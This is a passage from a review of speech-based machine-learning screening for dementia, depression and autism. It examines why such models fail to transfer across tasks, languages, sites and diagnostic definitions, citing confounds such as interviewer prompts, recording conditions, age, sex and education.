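Parsapoor, Alam and Mihailidis (2023), in *Performance of machine learning algorithms for dementia assessment*, made an early attempt to compare tasks. They concluded that picture description works better than story recall, and phone recordings better than recordings made through a web page. But only eight people described the picture and 14 recalled the story, and they don't say that the same people did both.

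Five of the eight people in the picture group had dementia, so labelling everyone as having dementia would be 63% accurate. Ten of the 14 in the story group were healthy, so labelling everyone healthy would be 71% accurate. Almost half of the text classifiers had exactly these accuracies. The reported difference between tasks (p = 0.005) comes from a test that treats 64 classifier scores per task as independent, although they all come from the same few people.

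The acoustic result for phones is even weaker. The 16 phone recordings came from four people, only one of whom had dementia, so a model can't be trained on one patient and tested on another. Some classifiers scored 100%, but they may have recognised that one person rather than dementia.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*, come much closer to changing only the task. They used a phone app to record 166 Chinese speakers. Each participant described the Cookie Theft picture and a New Year family dinner, named animals, and talked for up to three minutes about their family, hobbies and health. The researchers used scores on two cognitive tests to divide the participants into groups with normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia-level impairment.

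The team fine-tuned the audio model Kimi-Audio separately for each task. It then trained a joint model on the personal introductions, the English Cookie Theft recordings from ADReSS and ADReSSo, and the Mandarin corpus NCMMSC. The table gives results for the same 52 test speakers, none of whom were in the training data. Accuracy is the share of speakers whom the model assigned to the correct group out of three.

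| Task | Accuracy, model for this task (%) | AUC, model for this task | Accuracy, joint model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal introduction | 63.8 | 0.770 | 63.0 |
| Cookie Theft | 55.3 | 0.681 | 57.6 |
| Family dinner | 50.7 | 0.673 | 55.0 |
| Animal naming | 55.3 | 0.675 | 53.8 |

Cui and colleagues suggest that the personal introduction works best because speakers can choose and organise their own content. This is plausible, but there are simpler explanations. Three minutes of speech may give the model more evidence than a short picture description. The instructions also ask about health, so speakers may mention memory problems or a recent hospital visit, which would give the model a clue that has little to do with how they speak. The confidence intervals for the four tasks also overlap, so the ranking is uncertain.

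The joint model did about as well on the other three tasks as the models trained for them. It classified about two more people correctly on the family dinner, one more on the Cookie Theft picture, and about one fewer on animal naming. Changing the task therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy much when the language, phone and recruitment stay the same.

However, these tasks weren't entirely new to the joint model. It had trained on English descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture, and NCMMSC includes word fluency and picture description. It also had more training speakers than the single-task models, which may have offset any loss from the change of task. Training on the personal introductions alone and testing on the other three tasks would separate the two effects.

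Cui and colleagues also mention that pauses were removed from the NCMMSC recordings before release. This and the corpus's mixture of tasks could together explain why its share of silence showed the reverse of the expected pattern.

The Pitt corpus has healthy controls only for the picture description task, so *MEMOR-E* (2026) used a language model to generate healthy control answers for the other tasks. A classifier trained on such data can learn to tell human speech from generated text, and the team doesn't treat results with these controls as evidence of real-world generalization.

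### Reading and talking in depression

The Italian Androids corpus provides the best comparison of tasks for depression. In *The Androids Corpus*, Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli (2023) recorded 110 people, 58 of them depressed, reading a short fable and answering questions about everyday life, plus a few others who did only one of the two. A neural network trained and tested on the same task was 84.4% accurate on reading and 83.9% on interviews. Neither task was clearly easier, but these results don't show whether a model trained on one would work on the other.

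The length of the recordings suggests why it might not. Depressed participants took longer on average to read the fable than participants without depression, 52.9 seconds compared with 47.4. In the interviews they spoke for less time, 176 seconds compared with 208, excluding the interviewer's turns. If these durations are normally distributed, a model that treats a longer recording as a sign of depression would have an AUC of about 0.65 on reading and 0.39 on interviews. The team reports no significance test for the interview difference, but its averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.03. So the relationship between duration and depression probably does reverse between the two tasks, in almost the same people, language and setting.

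In *Effects of feature type, learning algorithm and speaking style for depression detection*, Mitra and Shriberg (2015) also compared read and spontaneous speech, using a corpus from a 2014 competition. Predictions from spontaneous speech had smaller errors, and the most useful features depended on the speaking style. Emotional content may matter too. In their later experiment on Mandarin speakers, Tao and colleagues argue that emotionally arousing questions help detection whether the emotion is positive or negative. But F1 varied by only about three points between question types, and the experiment had only 52 speakers, so this is weak evidence.

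One of the first tests across corpora changed the language, task and setting at once. Mitra, Shriberg and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-corpus depression prediction from speech*, trained models on German competition recordings and applied them to conversations between American clinicians and patients hospitalized for suicide risk, recorded at admission and again at release. Some of the models gave scores that correlated with clinicians' ratings of depression and with whether a recording came from admission or release. Some signal can therefore carry over to a new language, task and setting, though only some of the models detected it.

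*Speech and Text Foundation Models for Depression Detection* (Gómez-Zaragozá, Marín-Morales and colleagues, 2025) compared English interviews from an extended version of the DAIC corpus with casual Spanish conversations.

| Input | F1, English interviews | F1, Spanish casual talk |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | about 0.60 | about 0.60 |
| Text | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Both, using models fine-tuned on emotion recognition | 0.75 | 0.69 |

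The study appears to have trained and tested its models within each corpus, so the table compares how hard the corpora are and doesn't measure transfer between them. Possible causes of the lower text score in Spanish include the language, the quality of the language models and the topics discussed. Interviewers in the DAIC corpus ask about sleep, mood and therapy, whereas people chatting casually may never mention a symptom.

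### How follow-up questions reveal the label

In DAIC-WOZ, a human operator chooses from 191 fixed prompts for Ellie, the on-screen interviewer, to say. Ellie may ask whether a participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. The interview moves on if the answer is no, but otherwise Ellie asks how long ago the diagnosis was, whether the participant still goes to therapy and, if not, why they stopped.

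These follow-up questions therefore identify people with a history of depression, who are also more likely to have a high PHQ-8 score now. A model given only Ellie's words can label many participants correctly by checking whether Ellie asked the therapy question. It learns nothing about how depressed people speak, and this method fails when the interviewer asks everyone the same questions.

In *DAIC-WOZ*, a paper named after the corpus, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained text models on either the participants' words or Ellie's and tested them on the 35 interviews in the development set. One model was Longformer, a language model for long documents. The other was a graph network, which links words to the interviews they occur in and estimates how strongly each word suggests depression.

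Longformer had a macro-F1 of 0.72 with the participants' words and 0.84 with Ellie's. The graph network scored 0.85 and 0.88. These figures imply that Longformer made nine errors with the participants' words and five with Ellie's, while the graph network made five and four, a difference of only one person. When the team flagged only people whom both graph networks classified as depressed, macro-F1 reached 0.90, with three errors.

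The clue's location in the interview is stronger evidence than these small differences. Longformer scored 0.84 when trained on only the second half of Ellie's prompts, which contains most of the personal questions about mental health. That matched its score with the whole interview, but it scored 0.60 when trained on only the first half. In one interview, the graph network relied on only four of Ellie's questions. It did not use the question about a diagnosis of depression, presumably because Ellie also asks it of people who answer no.

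### Interviewer-only models on three corpora

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on DAIC-WOZ and extended it to E-DAIC and the Androids interviews. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which for Androids are averages over five rounds of testing on held-out participants.

| Test data | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | Graph network, participant | Graph network, interviewer |
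|---|---|---|---|---|
| Androids | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC, development set | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Using Ellie's words gave Longformer a 12-point advantage on the DAIC-WOZ development set in the 2024 study, but only a two-point advantage in this one. Both graph networks scored 26 points lower on the DAIC-WOZ test set than on the development set. The team had chosen each model's settings on the development set, so the development scores were probably too high. On the E-DAIC test set, Longformer did better with the interviewer's words (0.56) than with the participants' (0.40), the opposite of its result on the DAIC-WOZ test set.

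Such swings aren't surprising with about 50 test speakers. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, compared 96 versions of a model on E-DAIC, and the version that did best in cross-validation ranked twentieth on the official test set. The interviewer's words clearly carry some information about depression, but it is unclear from the American corpora whether they carry more than the participants' own words.

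The Androids result is much clearer, but harder to explain. The interviewers were told to speak as little as possible and to ask everyone the same questions, yet a model given only the interviewers' words scored 0.98. Watawana and colleagues found that the graph network focused on prompts about family, work and the previous week. If everyone heard these prompts, their presence alone can't distinguish depressed participants from the others.

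Part of the answer may be the amount of time outside the participants' turns. According to the corpus's creators, interviews lasted 199 seconds on average for depressed participants and 268 for controls. They call this difference not significant, but their averages and standard deviations imply a p-value well below 0.001. Subtracting the participants' speech leaves 22 seconds for depressed participants and 60 for controls. The interviewers may have asked controls more questions or phrased them at greater length. If so, even the length of the interviewer's transcript would help reveal the label.

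The transcripts may contain another clue, because some of the "interviewer's words" may reflect pauses or background noise. The team treated everything between the participants' turns as interviewer speech and transcribed it automatically. In one of the published E-DAIC excerpts, the interviewer's words include "Thanks for watching!", a phrase that speech recognisers often produce when nobody is talking. In the Pitt corpus, too, the diagnosis seems to have been predictable from the interviewer's voice partly because of how the recording sounded.

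### When the interviewer is a doctor

An interviewer's words can also contain a legitimate signal. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,108 ordinary visits to American primary care clinics, where doctors followed no depression script. In 253 visits, the patient's questionnaire score was in the depressed range. A general-purpose language model given no labelled examples reached an AUC of 0.736 from the patient's words, 0.743 from those of the doctor and other staff, and 0.774 from both.

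The doctors' words became informative later in the visit. The AUC from each speaker's first 128 tokens (words or parts of words) was 0.675 for the patient and 0.587 for the doctor. This fits with doctors responding to what patients tell them, although the doctors may also have known some patients' histories.

Using the doctor's words may therefore be reasonable in software meant for similar visits, but it is risky if the software will later be used with a different interviewer. A phone app that asks everyone the same five questions never reacts to an answer, so a model that relies on follow-up questions would have none to analyze. The model might also be least useful in the visits where it is most accurate, because a doctor who asks about therapy probably already suspects depression.

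### What remains after removing the prompts

Longformer's score on Androids falls from 0.98 to 0.79 without the interviewer's words. Models trained on participants' words alone use evidence from the whole interview instead of a few questions. But the answers still reveal some of the questions. Someone who says "no, I haven't gone to therapy since I was a teenager" reveals both the follow-up question and a history of treatment.

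Ishikawa and Duke tested how heavily text models depend on such content. They used a language model to find passages in E-DAIC interviews where participants talked a lot about symptoms and passages where they hardly did. They then applied their text and audio depression models to both kinds of passage from the same person.

The text model's predicted probability of depression was 0.42 higher in the symptom-heavy passages, while the audio model's barely changed. A person's questionnaire score is the same throughout the interview, so the text model was responding largely to the topic. Talking about poor sleep or hopelessness is real evidence of depression, but the score will be misleading in a task that doesn't prompt people to discuss such things. The audio model's stability is harder to interpret, because a model that has learned very little will also give similar scores to every passage.

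The team also compared a classifier that used only participants' words with a language model that read both sides of the interview. On E-DAIC, the classifier's AUC was 0.647 and the language model's was 0.825. Ishikawa and Duke argue that the language model can't exploit the prompts in the way Burdisso and colleagues describe, because it wasn't trained on the corpus's labels. This does prevent it from learning arbitrary rules, such as which prompt tends to come at a certain point. But a language model already associates questions about ongoing therapy with depression, so part of its advantage may still come from the interviewer.

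Ishikawa and Duke took two published models with scores of about 0.95 on their own corpora and tested them on other interviews without adjusting them. One is a text model trained on CMDC, the small Chinese corpus on which many systems get perfect scores. Its AUC was 0.672 on the MODMA interviews, which are also in Chinese. On PDCH, a set of 62 clinical consultations in Chinese, its AUC was between 0.42 and 0.56, depending on the severity threshold for depression. These losses could come from differences in interview format, diagnostic labels or recording conditions, but not from a change of language.

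The cut-off failed even more badly than the ranking. The macro-F1 scores imply that the CMDC model labelled all 62 people in PDCH as healthy and all 275 in E-DAIC as depressed.

The other model, trained on the Androids interviews, has separate speech and text parts. On CMDC, the speech part had an AUC of 0.768, but the text part had an AUC of 0.288, tending to rank healthy people above depressed ones. The text part uses an Italian language model, so its failure on Chinese is weak evidence about text models in general. The speech part did much worse on E-DAIC (0.518) and MODMA (0.482), so it may have done well on CMDC more because that corpus is unusually easy than because it detects signs of depression that carry over between interviews.

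## Autism: separating a change of task from a change of language

In autism research, a new corpus usually changes both the language and the speaking task. FEND, for example, uses French and Dutch corpora that differ in both, and it omits the transfer scores. A few other studies keep the task or the language fixed.

### Why autism is the hardest case

Children's voices change as they grow, so a small difference in age between two groups can look like a sign of autism. *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes software for children too young to talk that analyses crying, babbling and turn-taking with a caregiver, but these measures don't help with screening a ten-year-old.

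Autistic speech also varies from person to person, with some autistic people sounding monotonous and others having exaggerated, sing-song pitch. Suppose half the autistic children in a corpus vary their pitch one standard deviation more than controls on average, and the other half one standard deviation less. The amount of pitch variation would then distinguish autistic children from controls no better than chance (AUC 0.50). A model that measures distance from the control average in either direction would have an AUC of 0.64.

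The mix can also differ between corpora, which can reverse the marker even when the language and task are the same. The rule "more variation means autism" has an AUC of 0.59 if two thirds of the autistic children have exaggerated pitch, but 0.41 if only one third do.

The corpora are small, and most of the autistic participants are boys. Tasks range from repeating sentences to playing games. *Use of Automation Technologies and Data Mining in Speech Recognition for Autism* cites evidence that automated language measures can be reliable within one task but not across interviews, conversation and storytelling. Even the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, a standard assessment, mixes conversation with activities such as blowing bubbles, during which a child may say very little.

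Some systems don't screen for autism. ASDSpeech, developed for Hebrew, estimates severity among children already known to be autistic, so its results don't show whether it could tell them apart from other children.

### Danish and American boys

The clearest separation of task and language comes from a study of 132 boys, 74 of them autistic. All had verbal and cognitive abilities in the typical range. The 51 Danish boys, 24 of them autistic, retold stories and described short animated videos. The 81 American boys, 50 of them autistic, only retold stories. The boys provided 919 recordings in total, almost six hours of audio.

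The researchers removed the experimenter's voice, background noise, echo and hum, then calculated 87 acoustic measurements for each recording. They trained one model on the Danish videos, one on the Danish stories and one on the American stories. Each model consisted of five support vector machines that voted on every recording. The researchers then changed the test data in steps.

| Test data | What changed | Number of tests | F1 |
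|---|---|---|---|
| New boys from the same study, same task | Speakers | 3 | 0.59 to 0.89 |
| The same Danish boys, other task | Task | 2 | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Boys from the other country, retelling stories | Language, speakers, stories and study | 2 | 0.40 and 0.45 |

The starting scores already varied widely, even though the training procedure was the same and only the speakers were new. Small test sets may partly explain this, since one had only 36 recordings.

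Changing the task generally lowered the scores, even though the boys, the language and the day of recording stayed the same. The test seems to have included boys from the training data. Such speaker leakage tends to raise scores, so the true drop may be larger than the one in the table.

The model performed much worse when the language changed, and in some tests it misclassified every autistic boy. The F1 for the autistic class would be zero in those tests, so the reported scores are probably averages over both groups, for which guessing would yield about 0.5. The American boys were somewhat older, but restricting the comparison to boys of similar age gave the same result.

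The collapse doesn't prove that autism sounds different in Danish and English. The two studies also differed in their recording procedures and recruitment, and the type of classifier may have made matters worse. Its output for a recording $x$ is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}$$

where the $x_i$ are training recordings, $y_i$ is +1 for autistic boys and −1 for the others, and training determines the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$. The sign of $f(x)$ decides the label. If a new language or microphone moves all recordings far from the training examples, every exponential shrinks towards zero and $f(x)$ approaches $b$. Everyone then gets the same label, even if autistic and other boys still differ in the same way as before.

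The study included only boys because the original datasets had very few girls. In exploratory tests, the models also did poorly on girls, but there were too few girls for a firm conclusion.

### One task in three languages

*Towards Cross-lingual Automatic Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Condition in Children's Voices*, by Schmitt, Marchi and colleagues, used the same task in English, Hebrew and Swedish. An examiner visited each child at home, read out short stories and asked the child to imagine being the main character and speak with a particular emotion. A fourth group, in France, instead told the story of a picture book. Each group had 17 to 29 children.

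The team trained linear classifiers on two sets of acoustic measurements. The table shows average balanced accuracy, calculated from the published results.

| Training data | 88 measurements (%) | 6,373 measurements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same language, other speakers | 75 | 81 |
| One other language, same task | 54 | 51 |
| One other language, different task | 49 | 50 |
| All three other languages | 58 | 55 |

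Keeping the task the same barely helped models transfer between languages. Models trained on one language and tested on another performed close to chance whether or not the children had done the same task in both, and training on all three other languages raised average performance only slightly.

Schmitt and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to recording conditions. Rooms and background noise differed between languages, and between autistic and other children within a language. The scores of 75% and 81% may therefore be too high, which would make the drop look larger than it is.

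Age is another possible shortcut. The Swedish autistic children were 9.1 years old on average and the controls 6.8, although the paper describes the groups as matched. If ages follow a bell curve, ranking the Swedish children by age alone would give an AUC of about 0.86. The English and Hebrew autistic children were also older than their controls, by about 0.9 years. A model that relied on age should have transferred to some extent between these three languages, so the models probably didn't rely mainly on age.

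### Finnish, Slovak and French

In *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech*, Kakouros and Myllylä (2026) tested transfer across three less closely related languages. They divided the recordings into 8,212 utterances, calculated 88 acoustic measurements for each, and trained a classifier made of many decision trees. They trained it on other speakers of the same language in one test, and only on the other two languages in another.

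The F1 scores in the table are for the autistic class. If autistic children produced a share $p$ of the utterances, a model that calls every utterance autistic gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

| Test language | Autistic children | Other children | F1, same language | F1, language held out | F1, everything called autistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 6 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Slovak | 37 | 29 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
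| French | 6 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

None of the models beats this trivial rule on F1. The Finnish model's 84% accuracy is no better than the rule's, because autistic boys produced 84% of the Finnish utterances.

With Slovak held out, the model barely distinguished autistic children's utterances from other children's, although Kakouros and Myllylä call the transfer to Slovak and Finnish moderately successful. Its accuracy of 56% and F1 of 0.70 together imply that it flagged about 91% of the autistic children's utterances and about 89% of the other children's. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 51%. The model trained on Slovak had a slightly lower F1 but a balanced accuracy of roughly 62%.

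The model did worse than guessing in French. Its accuracy of 28% and F1 of 0.42 imply that it classified about 46% of autistic boys' utterances as autistic, and 95% of the other boys'. Some of the speech patterns it had learned to associate with autism must have been more common in the French controls, but there were only three controls, so one unusual voice could have had a large effect. The model probably did better than chance in Finnish, with an implied balanced accuracy between 56% and 69%, but that test had only 12 boys.

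Here too, the recordings differed in task as well as language. The Slovak children played a map game, taking turns with an experimenter to describe and follow a route, while the Finnish and French boys talked in groups. The Finnish and French recordings were also made in different settings depending on diagnosis. The Finnish autistic boys were recorded in a hospital programme for social skills and the controls at a school. The French autistic boys were recorded in speech therapy and the controls in a discussion the researchers arranged in another town. Kakouros and Myllylä noticed that the Finnish autistic boys spoke more expressively, possibly because they knew the clinicians better. If so, a model could end up using the effects of that familiarity as signs of autism.

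### Rhythm and intonation in English and Cantonese

In *Cross-linguistic patterns of speech prosodic differences in autism*, Lau, Patel and colleagues (2022) gave the same task to speakers of two very different languages, English and Cantonese. Participants aged 6 to 35 told the story of a wordless picture book about a boy looking for his frog. The team analysed 20 utterances from each of 66 English speakers and 48 Cantonese speakers, and half of the speakers in each language were autistic.

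The 8,640 rhythm features per person describe how loudness rises and falls over an utterance, a pattern that largely follows the syllables. The intonation features were 20 pitch values along each utterance, or 400 per person. The team condensed each set into fewer components, trained a linear classifier on these and tested it on people outside the training data. The table shows the median AUCs.

| Features | English | Cantonese | Both languages together |
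|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Intonation | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Rhythm distinguished autistic from non-autistic speakers significantly better than chance in both languages and in the combined data. Intonation did so only in English. Half the people recorded in each language were autistic, so recognising the language couldn't have helped the combined model classify speakers.

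Lau and colleagues didn't test transfer, however, because they never trained a model on one language and tested it on the other. A model trained on both languages can learn partly separate patterns for each. The rhythm result therefore shows that this feature is informative in both languages, but not that a model trained on Americans would work in Hong Kong.

Lau and colleagues suggest that Cantonese word tones change how autism affects intonation, or that lifelong practice with tones reduces the effect. A simpler explanation is the sex of the participants. Of the 33 autistic English speakers, 29 were male, compared with 15 of the 33 controls. Ranking the English speakers by sex alone would give an AUC of 0.71, almost exactly the same as ranking them by intonation. The Cantonese groups had similar shares of males, so sex would not have helped tell them apart. The team reports that a follow-up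 analysis ruled out sex and age as explanations for the English result. That makes the sex explanation less likely, but a sample with equal shares of males in both groups would settle the question more convincingly.

### What 95.9% on French sentences measures

The highest autism score in FEND is WavLM-Large's weighted F1 of 95.9% on CPSD, the French corpus. The corpus is useful for studying the voice because all the children repeat the same 26 sentences, but the score has two problems.

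The diagnosis label covers more than autism. *The INTERSPEECH 2013 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and colleagues, 2013) reports that the corpus has 64 typically developing children and 35 with a diagnosis. Only 22 of the 35 have autism or a related condition that didn't meet the full criteria. The other 13 have specific language impairment, which is a different disorder.

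FEND appears to count all 35 as autistic. One of its fusion models gave every CPSD recording the same label and was right 66.2% of the time. That is close to the share of typically developing children in the official test set (66.1%) and well below the share of all children without an autism-related diagnosis (79%). If FEND did count all 35 as autistic, about 37% of the "autistic" test recordings come from children with language impairment, and the 95.9% measures how well the model separates typical from atypical development.

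The other problem is the recording site. *CPSD — Child Pathological Speech Database* (Ringeval, Demouy and colleagues, 2011) describes the data as coming from two Paris hospitals. But *Classifying Language-Related Developmental Disorders from Speech Cues* (Bone, Chaspari and colleagues, 2013) reports that the typically developing children were recorded in school classrooms and only the children with a diagnosis were recorded in the two clinics. Schmitt and colleagues, who used recordings from the same French project, also mention recruiting controls from elementary schools.

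Bone and colleagues heard a distinct echo in the typically developing children's recordings. They then trained a simple classifier on only the average energy at each frequency below 400 Hz, and it separated typical from atypical development with a balanced accuracy of 79.7%. They attribute this mainly to the recording rooms. The children's voices could also contribute, because the typical group's energy peaks at about 230 and 460 Hz, as a common pitch and its first overtone would.

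The result for silences is harder to explain that way. Using only the low-frequency energy in stretches that software had marked as silent, the classifier sorted recordings into the four diagnostic groups with an average accuracy of 41%, compared with 25% for guessing. Bone and colleagues caution that errors in detecting the silences may have contributed to this result.

The researchers also tried measurements that depend less on the room, comparing the pitch and length of each speech sound with those of typically developing children saying the same sentence. Balanced accuracy was 73.4%, versus 92.8% with the competition's standard set of 6,373 measurements. The difference of about 19 points isn't all due to the rooms, since the larger set also captures voice quality and other properties that could differ between the groups. But 73% is a safer estimate than anything above 90% of how well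 the children's speech in these recordings distinguishes the groups.

High scores on CPSD are also a poor guide to how a speech model will do on other corpora. Dong and colleagues tested emotion2vec, a model designed to represent emotion in speech. They trained a new classifier for each corpus, but the model still scored only 60.1% on the Dutch corpus, compared with 94.8% on CPSD.

The French project provides direct evidence that changing the task can reverse a marker. When the children repeated sentences, those with a diagnosis produced longer utterances than typically developing children. Schmitt and colleagues report that their utterances were shorter when they told a story from a picture book. The project recruited one set of children for both tasks, so language can't explain the reversal. Bone and colleagues separated typical from atypical development with a balanced accuracy of 61.4%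 using only the time a child took to repeat each sentence. Applied to storytelling, the same rule would link a diagnosis to longer utterances, the opposite of what Schmitt and colleagues found.

### Is there one autistic voice?

Myllylä and Kakouros (2026), in *Cross-linguistic Prosodic Analysis of Autistic and Non-autistic Child Speech*, looked for differences between autistic and non-autistic children that were shared across the Finnish, Slovak and French recordings. They combined measurements that vary together into ten components and compared the groups, adjusting for age, sex, speaker and language. Across the three languages, autistic children had lower pitch, more variable loudness and a clearer, less breathy voice.

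These differences are less universal than the pooled analysis suggests. Slovak children make up 66 of the 87 speakers, and the French data alone showed no significant difference. The Finnish autistic boys also had clearer voices than the controls, but the two groups were recorded in different buildings, and background noise can make a voice seem less clear.

In Slovak, the controls seemed to have clearer voices than the autistic speakers. Myllylä and Kakouros cite this as a reason not to describe a single "autistic voice". The reversal is uncertain, because the component combines clarity with pitch and speaking rate, and a difference in pitch alone could have produced it.

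Pitch is stronger evidence against a single profile. Lau and colleagues cite several English studies in which autistic speakers had higher pitch and a wider pitch range, but studies of Thai and Japanese found a narrower range. In the Finnish, Slovak and French data, autistic speakers had lower pitch. Differences in age or task may explain some of these conflicts, but whatever the cause, a model that expects pitch to differ in the same direction in every group will fail in some of them.

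Timing is the best candidate for a shared cue. Besides their own rhythm results, Lau and colleagues cite a study in which autistic speakers of English and Danish had similar differences in pause length. The failure of the Danish and American models doesn't contradict this, because they could have missed a shared rhythm. They summarized whole recordings, using figures such as the median of each measurement, and discarded most of the information about how the sound changed from moment to moment. Training the rhythm classifier on the English picture-book stories and testing it on the Cantonese ones would show whether it carries over.

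## Different patients, diagnoses and cut-offs

"Depressed" means a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more in DAIC-WOZ, a high score on the Zung Self-Rating Depression Scale in EATD, and a psychiatrist's diagnosis in Androids. *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care* (Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues, 2026) analyses all three corpora, along with recordings from psychiatric intake labelled by PHQ-9 score. A model trained on one such corpus and tested on another is scored against a different definition of depression, even if the language and task are the same.

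A questionnaire measures recent symptoms, while a diagnosis can stay on record after treatment has relieved most of them. The two can differ even when made at the same time. Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, cite a meta-analysis in which a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more identified 85% of the people whom a diagnostic interview found depressed, and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. A speech model that reproduced the questionnaire results perfectly would make the same errors. Interviews aren't a perfect standard either, because clinicians don't always agree, as the 2026 review *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* points out.

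### Two questionnaires for the same women

Wiley and colleagues could change the depression label while keeping the women and their recordings the same. They recruited American women about 22 weeks into pregnancy, recorded them online and gave them two questionnaires, the PHQ-8 and a modified version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale. With a cut-off of 10 on both, 56% of the women counted as depressed on the PHQ-8 and 74% on the Edinburgh scale. The reported agreement between the two (a kappa of 0.41) implies that about 28% of the women counted as depressed on one questionnaire but not the other.

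The team then tested an open-source speech model that the American company Kintsugi had trained on calls from about 35,000 people. On recordings from 136 of the women, its AUC was 0.510 for the PHQ-8 labels and 0.645 for the Edinburgh labels. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.02 to 0.25.

One possible reason is that the PHQ-8 includes questions about sleep, appetite and energy, which pregnancy changes even in women who aren't depressed. The Edinburgh scale is mostly about mood. The model's scores correlated most with its items on crying, sadness and feeling overwhelmed, and hardly at all with the PHQ-8 items. But only the correlation with crying (0.26) remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The team hadn't planned the comparison, and its version of the Edinburgh scale used non-standard answer options, so the result needs replication.

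The model did better on two other corpora with PHQ-8 labels, so the PHQ-8 isn't always a poor target for it. Its AUC was about 0.71 on both DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC. These corpora appear to share most of the speakers tested, so the two results amount to little more than one.

### Established dementia and milder impairment

In dementia research, the labels differ mainly in how advanced the illness is. Cohen and colleagues found that pauses were 1.20 standard deviations longer than controls' in Alzheimer's disease and 0.62 longer in MCI. Suppose the cut-off is 0.60, halfway between the averages for controls and Alzheimer's patients. If pause lengths are normally distributed with equal spread, the test flags 73% of the Alzheimer's patients and 27% of the controls. In a clinic whose patients have MCI, the same cut-off flags only 51% of them and still flags 27% of healthy people.

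Huang and colleagues treat detecting Alzheimer's disease and detecting mild cognitive impairment as separate tasks. They note that diagnostic criteria, other illnesses and patients' age and background can all change how a measurement relates to the diagnosis. Their review covers 83 studies of methods for making models transfer, using brain scans and other signals as well as speech. Most address differences in equipment or, less often, differences between sites, and few address differences between patient populations.

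### From Aachen to Oldenburg

The clearest example for depression comes from two German psychiatric clinics. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026) asked patients and controls in Aachen and Oldenburg to describe one positive and one negative life event. Participants at both sites spoke German and heard the same recorded instructions, so differences in language or task can't explain a drop in performance. However, the two sites used different tablet models and tested different people. The BDI-II in the table is a self-report questionnaire on depressive symptoms, scored from 0 to 63.

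| Group | People | Average age | Years of education | Average BDI-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aachen, controls | 52 | 26 | 14.1 | 3.9 |
| Aachen, patients | 44 | 26 | 12.4 | 26.4 |
| Oldenburg, controls | 19 | 42 | 13.1 | 2.7 |
| Oldenburg, patients | 20 | 38 | 11.1 | 16.5 |

The team had earlier reached an AUC of 0.93 from speech in the Aachen group alone. For the new study, it trained models on all the Aachen participants and tested them on the 39 people in Oldenburg.

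| Input to the model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Speech, adjusted for age and education | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Age, sex and education | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| BDI-II | 0.82 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| BDI-II and speech | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| BDI-II and speech, adjusted | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The speech model flagged 19 of the 20 patients, but also 13 of the 19 controls. Its AUC had a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.75, so it probably distinguished patients from controls slightly better than chance. A model using only age, sex and education did at least as well.

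The scores of 0.93 and 0.63 came from different models, so the fall between them doesn't show how much a single model lost. The earlier score came from a support vector machine using ten speech measurements, and the Oldenburg score from a decision tree using 20. The team tried five types of model and reported the best for each input. It doesn't make clear whether it chose the best models by their Oldenburg scores, which would make those scores slightly too high.

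Milder illness in Oldenburg probably explains part of the drop. The gap in average BDI-II score between patients and controls was 22.4 points in Aachen and 13.8 in Oldenburg. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a difference in speech of about 2.1 standard deviations between the two groups. If that difference shrank in the same proportion as the BDI-II gap, to about 1.3 standard deviations, the AUC would still be 0.82, so something else must account for the rest of the drop.

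### Age and education as shortcuts

The patients had less education than the controls at both sites. If years of education follow a bell curve, ranking the Oldenburg participants by education alone would give an AUC of about 0.78, not far below that of the BDI-II. Vocabulary and sentence structure can reflect schooling, so a speech model may capture differences in education even if education is not an input. Those differences would not help identify depression in a clinic where depressed and healthy people have similar schooling.

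Menne and colleagues tried to remove the effects of age and education from the speech measurements, and the AUC fell to 0.59. With only 39 people, this drop is too small to show how much of the original score came from education. The team estimated the adjustment from the Aachen group, most of whom were in their twenties, then applied it to people who were 40 on average. If the voice changes differently in middle age, the adjusted measurements will still contain an effect of age.

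A speaker's sex can affect a model's scores even when everyone in the training data is female. Wiley and colleagues trained their own acoustic model on the pregnant women and applied it to the men and women in DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC. Its scores detected depression at about chance level (AUC 0.48 to 0.51) but separated male from female speakers with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.63.

### Which markers survived the move

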